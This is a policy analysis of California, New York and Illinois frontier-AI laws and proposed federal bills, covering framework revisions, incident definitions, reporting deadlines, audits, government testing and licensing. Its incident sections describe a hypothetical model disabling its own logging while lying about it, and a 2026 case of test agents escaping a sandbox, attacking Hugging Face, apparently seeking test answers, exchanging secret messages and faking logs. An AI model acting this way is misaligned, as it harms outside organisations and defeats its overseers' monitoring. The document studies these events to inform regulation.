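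The law may require even less of a company that keeps two documents. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu found that the framework's clause on revisions follows the statute almost word for word, and Stelling and colleagues judged the Responsible Scaling Policy more comprehensive. If the law binds a company only to its compliance document, the company can keep its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one and change them whenever it likes. To prevent this, drafters could require the legal framework to include every public commitment the company makes about catastrophic risk, but companies would then probably make fewer such commitments.

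For a company that already publishes a good framework and system cards, the new writing SB 53 requires consists of internal-use summaries, explanations of redactions and justifications for changes. Lawyers will also review every sentence more carefully, because the company now has to comply with what it publishes. Companies that used to publish little have much more work to do, and most of the law's benefit comes from making them do it. The claim that SB 53 adds little burden is therefore roughly right for companies that already publish well, but for them the law does little beyond guarding against a later decline.

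### Objections about secrets and paperwork

Without a duty to justify redactions, a reader couldn't distinguish a trade secret from an embarrassing test result. The trade associations argued that this duty is "less effective" than never having to disclose confidential information at all. They are right that it protects secrets less well, since competitors can learn from the description of a redaction that something is there, but the law already allows a developer to keep the description vague where precision would defeat the purpose. A more serious weakness is that nobody routinely checks whether a redaction was necessary. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies, whereas SB 53's clause on redactions requires only that the developer keep them.

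It is hard to say how much secret material is at stake. The public documents contain descriptions and summaries, not model weights or training methods, and several competitors had been publishing similar documents voluntarily for years. That suggests the commercial risk is tolerable, although companies chose what to include in the voluntary documents.

The associations' worry about the state's archive is stronger. Criminals and foreign governments would be interested in a collection of summaries on how the most powerful unreleased models might escape control or assist an attack. California orders its emergency office to take "all necessary precautions" and to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. New York requires "all reasonable precautions". Neither phrase sets a security standard. Once all three state laws are fully in force, there will be three archives to protect.

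To support the point, the associations quoted the working group's advice that developers should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully and first warn those who can fix them. The passage gives them only weak support, because it concerns wider disclosure and begins by saying that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security. A confidential summary is closer to what the working group recommended than to what it warned against. The archive exists because legislators took internal-use assessments out of public view. If developers instead published redacted assessments on their own websites, as the earlier bill proposed, the state would have no secret collection to lose.

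The associations also called the three-month cycle unnecessary. That complaint has little force in California, where a developer can choose another reasonable schedule without permission. It has more force in New York, where the office could insist on the default. A company that followed the default in both states would file eight summaries a year, though much of the text could presumably be identical. The case for frequent filing is that a company may train a model, use it internally for a few months and then replace it, so an annual summary would arrive after the risk had passed. A drafter could instead tie filing to events, such as the first extensive internal use of a more capable model. Companies would then avoid empty updates, and the state would learn of changes sooner.

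### Whether publication changes conduct

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organization, produced the best measurement of what companies had promised before these laws took effect. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and up to 100% for exemplary treatment, and "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

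Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the gap reflects what companies chose to adopt rather than what was possible. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without saying what would count as severe.

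The researchers call their benchmark aspirational, so low scores were to be expected. The study also measures documents, so a careless company that writes well can outscore a careful one that writes little. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Even with those reservations, the scores show that requiring developers to have a framework guarantees little. A developer could comply with SB 53 by publishing one that scored no better than the median.

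Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* reaches a similar verdict by assessing the law itself. It rates SB 53 against ten principles on a four-level scale and finds three only partly met, five vaguely addressed and two absent. Transparency is only partly met because the law produces plenty of disclosure but has no way of checking that anyone understands it. The analysis concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". That understates the law's requirements, since large developers must also publish assessment results and comply with what they have written. The two principles rated absent, data stewardship and explainability, are outside what SB 53 was meant to regulate.

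Research on other disclosure laws gives more reason for caution. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines rules that make developers describe their training data, and identifies three gaps between such rules and their aims. There is a specification gap when the required information can't serve the stated purpose. For example, a writer can't tell from a general summary of the data whether a model was trained on her book. There is an enforcement gap when nobody can tell whether a disclosure is true, and an impact gap when accurate information changes nothing, often because few people read or understand it.

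The specification gap carries over to safety bills fairly directly. If the purpose is to let outsiders judge whether a model is safe enough to release, a summary of an assessment may not show whether the test was any good. The enforcement gap is somewhat narrower, at least for released models. Inferring training data from a finished model is extremely hard, but outside researchers can test whether the model will help with a cyberattack. They can't test a model that never leaves the company, so the enforcement gap remains in full for internal-use summaries. The impact gap is probably smaller too. Shen and colleagues compare data disclosures with nutrition labels, which depend on busy consumers reading them. The likely readers of a safety framework are regulators, researchers, journalists and competitors, and a few attentive ones may be enough for the disclosure to have an effect.

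Those readers need to notice when a company changes its promises. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of the twelve companies' frameworks and compared consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. He then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn what had changed. Across eight revisions that came with an account, the answer was no for 64% of material changes. That figure includes cases where the company mentioned the general area but not the specific change. The companies did not mention 30% of changes at all.

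Some 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and companies were less likely to point out changes that weakened commitments than changes that strengthened them. For example, Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that accelerates research compared with "2020–2024 rates", and gave a doubling as an illustration. The company wrote only "historical rates" in the next version, but described the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement.

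Zhu also compared revisions before and after 1 January 2026, when SB 53's duty to justify changes began. Companies failed to identify 60% of changes before that date and 67% after. The two groups contain different companies, so these figures do not show that the law failed.

| Developer | Not clearly identified, before 2026 | Not clearly identified, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56% | 67% |
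| Google DeepMind | 75% | 48% |
| OpenAI | 57% | None traced |
| Meta | None traced | 67% |
| Microsoft | None traced | 86% |
| Naver | None traced | 71% |

Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear on both sides of the comparison, and they moved in opposite directions. Naver is a South Korean company whose revision may be unrelated to California's law. The comparison therefore can't show whether the law helped or hurt, although a large, general improvement would probably have been visible. The measurements are also limited because Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. When he counted sections of a framework instead of individual commitments, the overall share fell from 64% to 49%.

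xAI is missing from the table because it published no account of any of its four revisions. The latest, in June 2026, contained 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. SB 53 was in force by then, and a large frontier developer that materially modifies its legal framework owes the public a justification. Whether xAI broke that rule depends on its revenue and on how a court would read "material modification". It is the kind of case that would show whether the duty means anything.

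Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction, in a form readers can check against the text. A marked-up comparison of the two versions would meet most of this requirement. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for version 3, which was the largest. When Zhu traced one of the marked-up revisions, the comparison showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries missed two. Software can produce such a comparison in seconds, so requiring one would add almost no burden, but readers would still have to work out which of several hundred edits matter. Drafters should also require companies to keep old versions online. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so nobody outside the company can now check the changelog against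 them.

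## Choosing which incidents to report and how fast

A reporting duty depends mainly on which events count as incidents and how long a developer has to report them. So far, the definition of an incident has mattered more than the deadline. When AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in the summer of 2026, California's 15-day deadline made no difference because a state official concluded that no reportable incident had occurred. Comparisons of state laws tend to focus on deadlines, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) does, because California, New York and Illinois define incidents in almost identical words but set different deadlines.

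### What counts as an incident

SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing a death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

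Deception is the only incident category that can apply before anyone suffers harm. Stolen weights and loss of control are reportable only after a death or injury. A catastrophic risk is reportable only once it causes harm, presumably on the statutory scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

The categories used to be wider. Legislators added the limit to actual harm late, to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Winshell (2025) pointed out in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that New York's bill still covered hacks that might cause harm. The version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm", according to the National Law Review. The 2026 amendments to the New York State Senate's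 *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced that wording with California's four categories, which the Illinois General Assembly also used.

If thieves copy a frontier model's weights but nobody has yet been harmed, none of the three states requires a report. The developer can't get the weights back, and the thieves can remove the model's safeguards and run it indefinitely. The theft becomes reportable if they use the model to injure someone, but by then a warning is much less useful. The $1 billion damage test doesn't cover the theft either, even though New York and Illinois count intangible property. Only the thieves have acted, and a catastrophic risk must involve the model itself doing something on the statutory list, such as evading its developer's control.

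Suppose that a developer's engineers are using a model for everyday programming, not testing it, and it switches off the logging of its own work while telling them that logging is on. The model has deceived its developer to get around monitoring, so the developer must report the episode in all three states if it demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. None of the laws explains how to judge that or what baseline to use, and the developer makes the first judgment from evidence that only it holds. It might reasonably decide that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or it might reach the same conclusion to avoid an embarrassing report, and an outsider would struggle to tell which. The category wouldn't apply if the model had deceived a customer instead.

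### When the clock starts and stops

SB 53's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, starts the reporting period when the developer discovers the incident. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, starts that period earlier and makes it much shorter.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
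| Clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | Learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| First official summary of reports | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

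A deadline's starting point can matter as much as its length. In the programming example, engineers might notice gaps in the logs on day 1 and learn on day 4 that the model made them and lied about it. On day 12 they might finish the analysis showing that the episode increased catastrophic risk. If discovery means finishing the analysis, California's deadline is day 27. Illinois could argue that the developer had grounds for a reasonable belief on day 4, so the report was due on day 7. New York's text is less clear because it gives two starting points joined by "or". The state would presumably apply whichever comes first, but a company could argue that it had until 72 hours after its own determination, an argument Illinois avoided by leaving out the determination.

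The trade associations that wanted SB 53 amended accepted in a joint letter that 15 days might be a reasonable period, but they wanted flexibility because "all facts may not be known" by then. That is probably true of any complicated failure, but the report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can file an amended report if it learns more. New York and Illinois also accept short reports and later amendments, which makes 72 hours manageable for a company that already has people investigating.

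The hardest part of an early report to write is the explanation of why the event qualifies as an incident. In a case of deception, the developer has to explain how its own model increased the risk of a catastrophe, perhaps before it is sure that the model did, so a cautious lawyer will want to wait. Drafters could require the first report to include only the facts that led the developer to suspect an incident, and leave the classification for a second report.

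But none of the three states requires a second report. Their laws say only that a developer "may" amend its first one, so a company could file a vague report on time and never add to it. The 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure handles this better. It also gives companies 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, but it requires them to send updates when they learn something substantial, until the incident is over. A similar duty would address the associations' objection without leaving the state with only the company's first, least informed account.

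All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so CSIS counts California among the places that vary their deadlines by severity. The developer must tell the appropriate authority, such as the police. The Assembly committee explained that the developer must still file its ordinary report with the state afterwards. The committee's example of a 24-hour case was a developer detecting that its model had helped create a bioweapon.

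Read literally, the rule may not cover that example. It applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, so the event must already fit one of the four categories. An unreleased weapon hasn't harmed anyone yet, and neither have stolen weights held by someone planning an attack. A developer would surely call the police in either case, but an emergency rule shouldn't apply only after someone has been injured. Drafters can fix this by applying the 24-hour duty to any event that involves a frontier model and poses an imminent risk of death.

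The usual argument for fast reporting is that it lets others protect themselves. New York's legislature wrote that timely reports keep public authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks". It is less clear what the authorities can then do. California's office may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and the other two states have similar lists. None of the lists includes other developers or the company that an AI system has attacked. Unless an official finds another way to warn them, a report that arrives in 72 hours protects them no better than one that arrives in 15 days. A drafter who wants the shorter deadline should also give the agency the power to issue warnings and the staff to write them.

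### The intrusions of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were apparently looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their AI had also entered outside organizations' systems without permission. Reuters later tied OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local.

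Only one of the three state laws, California's, was then in force. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

He was clearly right about three of the categories. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but there was no reported death or injury, which rules out the loss-of-control category and would have ruled out the weights category. An autonomous cyberattack can qualify as a catastrophic risk, but nothing published suggests damage close to $1 billion.

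Whether the incident counts as deception under the law is a closer question. The law's exclusion for evaluations appears only in the deception category and covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer to get around its controls. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. According to an independent report by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring, and a hacking test isn't obviously designed to make a model do that.

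Whether OpenAI had to report would then depend on whether the episode demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. There is a decent case that it did, since about 1,200 agents found the place where the messages were kept and about 700 of them joined the attack. But for the test, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would normally be on, so the agents' conduct may be weaker evidence of the risk from its released products. Snow gave his opinion before METR published its findings in late August. Bauer-Kahan's office has since said it is unclear whether any of the year's incidents were reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). That seems a better reading of the text than Snow's unqualified no.

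The reporting deadline would have been just as hard to settle. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, two months before it disclosed the intrusion. If the law had covered the incident, the state and OpenAI could have disagreed about whether "discovering" it meant noticing the irregular activity, learning that the models had reached the internet, or connecting the models to the attack on Hugging Face.

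The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem. That limit is sensible if criminals steal a developer's payroll records, but it is harder to defend when the developer's own models carry out the attack. A spokesperson for Newsom replied to critics that the governor had signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047 and that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

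Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong, though unfinished. He later told Mission Local that he thought SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. He is probably right about the reporting requirement. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased, but it couldn't have justified not reporting on the grounds that nobody was injured.

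A report under SB 53 might not have changed much here. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion itself, and its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, as KQED noted. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation without needing a report. The public wouldn't have seen a report, because California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. Mandatory reporting matters most when a company would prefer to keep quiet, and nobody outside the companies knows how often that has happened. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

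### Near misses and the risk of too many reports

Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, are far more common than disasters and often have the same causes, so investigators can learn from them before a disaster happens. They are especially useful for AI, where there have been few disasters to study. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points to reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and pharmaceuticals as precedents. It also warns that new abilities can emerge after a model's release and create kinds of incident that nobody anticipated. A closed list of four categories will tend to miss these incidents.

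Under a broad definition, staff who must report every trivial oddity get tired of it and write careless reports, and officials who receive thousands of reports may overlook the one that matters. If a law made every unrequested action by a model reportable, a company with hundreds of millions of users might have to report thousands of incidents a day. SB 1047 and the first version of New York's bill avoided this by also requiring evidence of increased risk. A definition also needs a rule for counting incidents. The attack on Hugging Face could be one incident or 700, depending on whether the law counts attacks or agents.

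A proposed federal rule on reporting cyberattacks gives an idea of what a much larger system would cost. In April 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organizations and bring in about 210,000 reports by 2033. It expected the rule to cost industry $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion. That is roughly $5,700 per report for the government and $6,700 for industry, which includes the costs of organizations that read the rule but never have to file. These were forecasts, but they show that receiving and using reports can cost nearly as much as writing them.

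Frontier AI is nowhere near that scale. Companies disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents in the second half of 2026, according to Lost Coast Outpost, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. If fifty such incidents a year were reportable, and each cost ten times the cyber average because it was harder to investigate, the industry would spend a little over $3 million a year. A state office with a few capable analysts could read fifty reports carefully. Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent as models improve, and they list how to triage incident information among California's early decisions. For now, the worry about flooding the office with reports justifies defining near misses carefully but not excluding them.

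U.S. aviation agencies address the reluctance to report safety problems by protecting people who do. NASA runs a confidential system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others to describe problems, including their own mistakes. NASA removes identifying details from the reports and can alert the industry to hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules, generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person filed a report within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and the government would probably never have heard about most of these problems otherwise.

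The state AI laws offer confidentiality but no such immunity. An incident may well reveal that a large developer broke its own safety framework, which can lead to a penalty. In Illinois the report goes straight to the attorney general, who brings the penalty cases. California's office may share reports with other state agencies, and New York's office must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. Developers therefore have a reason to decide that an ambiguous episode doesn't count as a reportable incident.

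Immunity would be harder to justify for companies than for pilots, because a pilot who admits to a mistake risks a career, while a frontier developer risks a fine it can easily afford. A broad waiver could also excuse serious negligence. It would probably be better to copy only part of the aviation model. A law could bar regulators from using a prompt near-miss report as evidence for a penalty, while still letting them punish a company that hid the event or harmed someone. It could also send these reports to technical staff who don't bring cases, much as pilots report to NASA, which is outside the enforcement agency.

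*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, to gather as much evidence as possible. SB 53 appears to do this by letting the public report incidents to the state too. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review the public's. But the public's channel is for critical safety incidents, the same four categories that developers must report. Users are unlikely to know whether a model has deceived its developer, and much more likely to notice strange behavior that hasn't injured anyone. A voluntary channel is most useful if it covers incidents that developers don't have to report. The law does encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold, but only if those incidents are just as severe.

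### Redrawing the definition

A month after disclosing the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The current definition covers a model that "was trained" above the compute threshold, so it is unclear whether a partly trained model qualifies.

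OpenAI proposed covering conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" would extend reporting to near misses, which would be a real change. The rest of the wording is narrow and fits little besides the attack on Hugging Face. It would not cover a breakout that stayed within OpenAI's own network, however alarming, and it might not cover the hijacking of a website that held nothing confidential. Developers would still not have to report the theft of a model's weights by human criminals, because the victim is the developer and the model has done nothing.

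Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would change which companies SB 53 covers, lower the law's threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents. Wiener supports amending the law. Andrew Doris of Secure AI Project, which backs AB 1, said that SB 53 "may have made Californians somewhat safer, but certainly not safe".

AB 1's lower injury threshold for catastrophic risk would not by itself have made the summer's intrusions reportable, because none is known to have injured anyone. It would make the deception category easier to meet, since a model would only have to increase the risk of a single serious injury. Safety frameworks, risk summaries and the ban on misleading statements also depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, so developers would have to assess and manage a far wider set of dangers. AB 1's other change,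 a duty to disclose loss-of-control incidents, addresses the summer's failure directly and burdens developers much less. A drafter who only wants to fix reporting could adopt that duty, make the theft of model weights reportable without requiring an injury, and leave the definition of catastrophic risk unchanged.

Legislators can take up AB 1 when they return in January 2027. California's first anonymized, aggregated summary of incident reports is due the same month. The summary will cover only critical safety incidents that the state has reviewed, so if Snow's reading of the law is right, it will omit the intrusions that prompted the bill.

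## Adding outside audits, government testing and release approval

Safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports all come from the developer. An official who reads one usually can't tell whether the developer ran the tests it describes, or whether the tests were any good. Legislators can require an outside check, and some of the checks in recent bills are far more demanding than others.

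| Option | What it can establish | Main costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | What the company is willing to state, with penalties if it lies | Staff time and some disclosure | SB 53, RAISE Act |
| Audit against the company's own framework | Whether the company did what it promised | Auditors' fees and access to internal records | Illinois's SB 315 |
| Audit against an outside standard | Whether the company's precautions are good enough | Deeper access, and the expense of meeting the standard | July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act |
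| Government testing | What the model can do, according to someone the company didn't hire | Access to unreleased models, some delay, secrets in government hands | SAFE AI Act draft |
| Approval before release | Whether an official accepts the evidence before the model goes on sale | Possibly long delay | MONITOR Act |

A drafter can combine these. The MONITOR Act, for instance, would require government approval but leave the testing to private organizations.

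### Auditing a company's own promises

SB 1047 would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 to check compliance with the bill's main safety duties, including its ban on unreasonably risky releases. The auditor would therefore have had to assess the model as well as the paperwork. SB 53 originally proposed a narrower audit, starting in 2030, of whether a large developer had substantially complied with its own safety plan. Legislators deleted that requirement in September 2025. Illinois then set 2028 as the start date for its yearly independent audits.

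The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework. Some failures are visible to the public, such as xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card. But only someone with access to internal records can find out whether a company tested the final version of a model or an earlier one, or whether it had switched on the safeguards that its report describes. Providing that access is probably a bigger burden for the developer than the auditor's fee, since the auditor has to read unredacted test results and question the staff who produced them.

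A yearly audit causes almost no delay because it covers what a company has already done. This also means it can come too late, because the company may have replaced a model by the time the auditor reports on it.

The audit is also only as demanding as the framework. A company could fully follow a framework no better than the median in SaferAI's study and receive a clean report. Audits may even make frameworks vaguer, because a company can't fail an audit on a promise it never made clearly. The first version of SB 53 would have addressed this by having the auditor also list any parts of the framework too unclear to check. A drafter who wants only a compliance audit should copy that provision.

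The same version of SB 53 required the audit team to include someone with expertise in corporate compliance and someone with technical expertise in the safety of foundation models. An auditor in Illinois will need both kinds of expertise, because an accountant can establish that a company held a required meeting, but probably not that its test adequately measured the model's knowledge of bioweapons.

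Independence is harder to secure than expertise. An auditor that owns no shares in a developer may still depend on it if the developer chose the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. Evidence from pollution control suggests that this kind of dependence can seriously distort audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under the usual arrangement, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

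Judging a safety framework is less clear-cut than measuring smoke, so repeat checks would work less well for AI, but random assignment and a central fund would transfer easily. A state could charge each large developer a fee and choose the auditor itself. California has gone part of the way. The Governor of California lists two recently signed laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for risk. Officials could remove a bad auditor from a registry, but the developer would still be the auditor's customer.

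### Auditing against an outside standard

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed, compares a stricter kind of audit to "an independent crash test", which measures how well a car protects its passengers regardless of what the manufacturer promises. The op-ed defends a proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, define acceptable risk with help from other agencies.

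The bill they introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, used both kinds of audit. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have needed a yearly compliance audit and would have published a redacted report. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have had to retain an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put about five companies in that top tier. The $2 billion laboratory from the earlier comparison would have needed the audit, but no verification organization unless its spending reached $10 billion.

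The verification organization would have continuously assessed whether a company's precautions were adequate, which the bill defined as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That goes well beyond checking whether a company keeps its promises, but the standard may still allow large risks. Suppose a model brings $100 billion of benefits a year and has a 5% yearly chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion a year, so the model passes. Few people would accept that risk from any other product. Drafters could address this by setting a maximum probability for each kind of catastrophe, although nobody can yet estimate those probabilities with much confidence.

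Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal cosponsor. The new version still relies on verification organizations, but it is the least prescriptive of the three main federal proposals and has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues.

A California state report went further in November 2026, recommending that the state itself set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommended powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Four outside experts advised on the report, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide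 whether to adopt the recommendations.

The White House has moved faster by relying on voluntary commitments. Under its Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, developers are supposed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, a deadline that Hashim and colleagues also noted. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) names the six companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose auditors a month before they know everything the auditors will check. The accord will still be useful if it shows how many credible auditors there are and what access they can get. But a company that breaks its commitment by hiring a weak auditor, or none, won't be breaking the law.

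### Government testing

Government testers don't depend on developers for repeat business as private auditors do, though private auditors can still be thorough. The SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, whether publicly or only internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

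Testing before internal use would close a gap in the state laws, which rely on companies' own summaries of what their unreleased models might do. Resident evaluators could also notice things nobody would put in a summary, such as a test that engineers repeated until the model passed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the operators. That risk is even greater in AI, because evaluators might later want jobs at the laboratory, and AI companies pay several times a government salary.

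Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons. Jacobs pointed to companies that "write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments. Her Republican colleague Celeste Maloy said more mildly that developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a model goes into wide use. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast companies' models grow in capability and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use this authority to ban fully automated AI research. They call SAFE the strongest of the three proposals. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately.

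California legislators have a similar idea, but would use private auditors instead of officials. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a December proposal to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Resident auditors would see problems sooner than auditors who visit once a year. Their value depends heavily on who can dismiss them. Sharing an office with a developer already gives auditors a reason to be lenient, and they would have another if the developer could dismiss them.

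A government can test models without having the power to stop them. OpenAI's federal blueprint would make a CAISI evaluation mandatory before release, but CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. The deadline protects companies from a slow or understaffed agency, but it also means that cutting the agency's budget would be enough to weaken testing.

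Testing would not require many people. If five companies each deployed eight important new models a year, counting internal use, and each test took a team four weeks, testers would need 160 team-weeks a year. Four teams could manage that. With ten specialists in each team at a full cost of $500,000 a person, they would cost $20 million a year. Companies release models in clusters and some tests take longer, so real testing might need more staff, but even five times that cost would fit within the $100 million a year that a June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have authorized for CAISI. The July bill gave the work to a new office but included almost nothing about setting it up, according to another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill also dropped the draft's special authority to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, which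 may matter more than the funding.

### Approval before release

Under a licensing system, a developer must satisfy the government before it releases a model. Normally, a developer can release a model unless an official finds a reason to intervene. The difference is greatest when a regulator can't tell whether a model is dangerous. The regulator could hold the model back under a licensing system, but would have to let it go ahead under an emergency power.

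Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system for advanced models. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" who could evaluate and report risks, and wrote that only legislation could require them at every company. A year earlier, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a Department of Energy program to collect data on dangers such as loss of control. According to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), developers would have had to submit information and could not have deployed a model until they complied.

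The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 took the opposite approach. The Commerce Secretary could have suspended or restricted a model only after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would have expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Developers could have demanded a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and then gone to court. These are good protections against a careless or vindictive official. But the government would have had to recognize the danger in time, and a model whose weights are already public can't be recalled.

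Delay is the main objection to licensing, and a serious one for companies whose products may be out of date within months. But American developers already lack complete freedom to release models. The Center for American Progress says OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July 2026 Axios reported that the Trump administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the restriction "bad news". Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as formalizing this practice.

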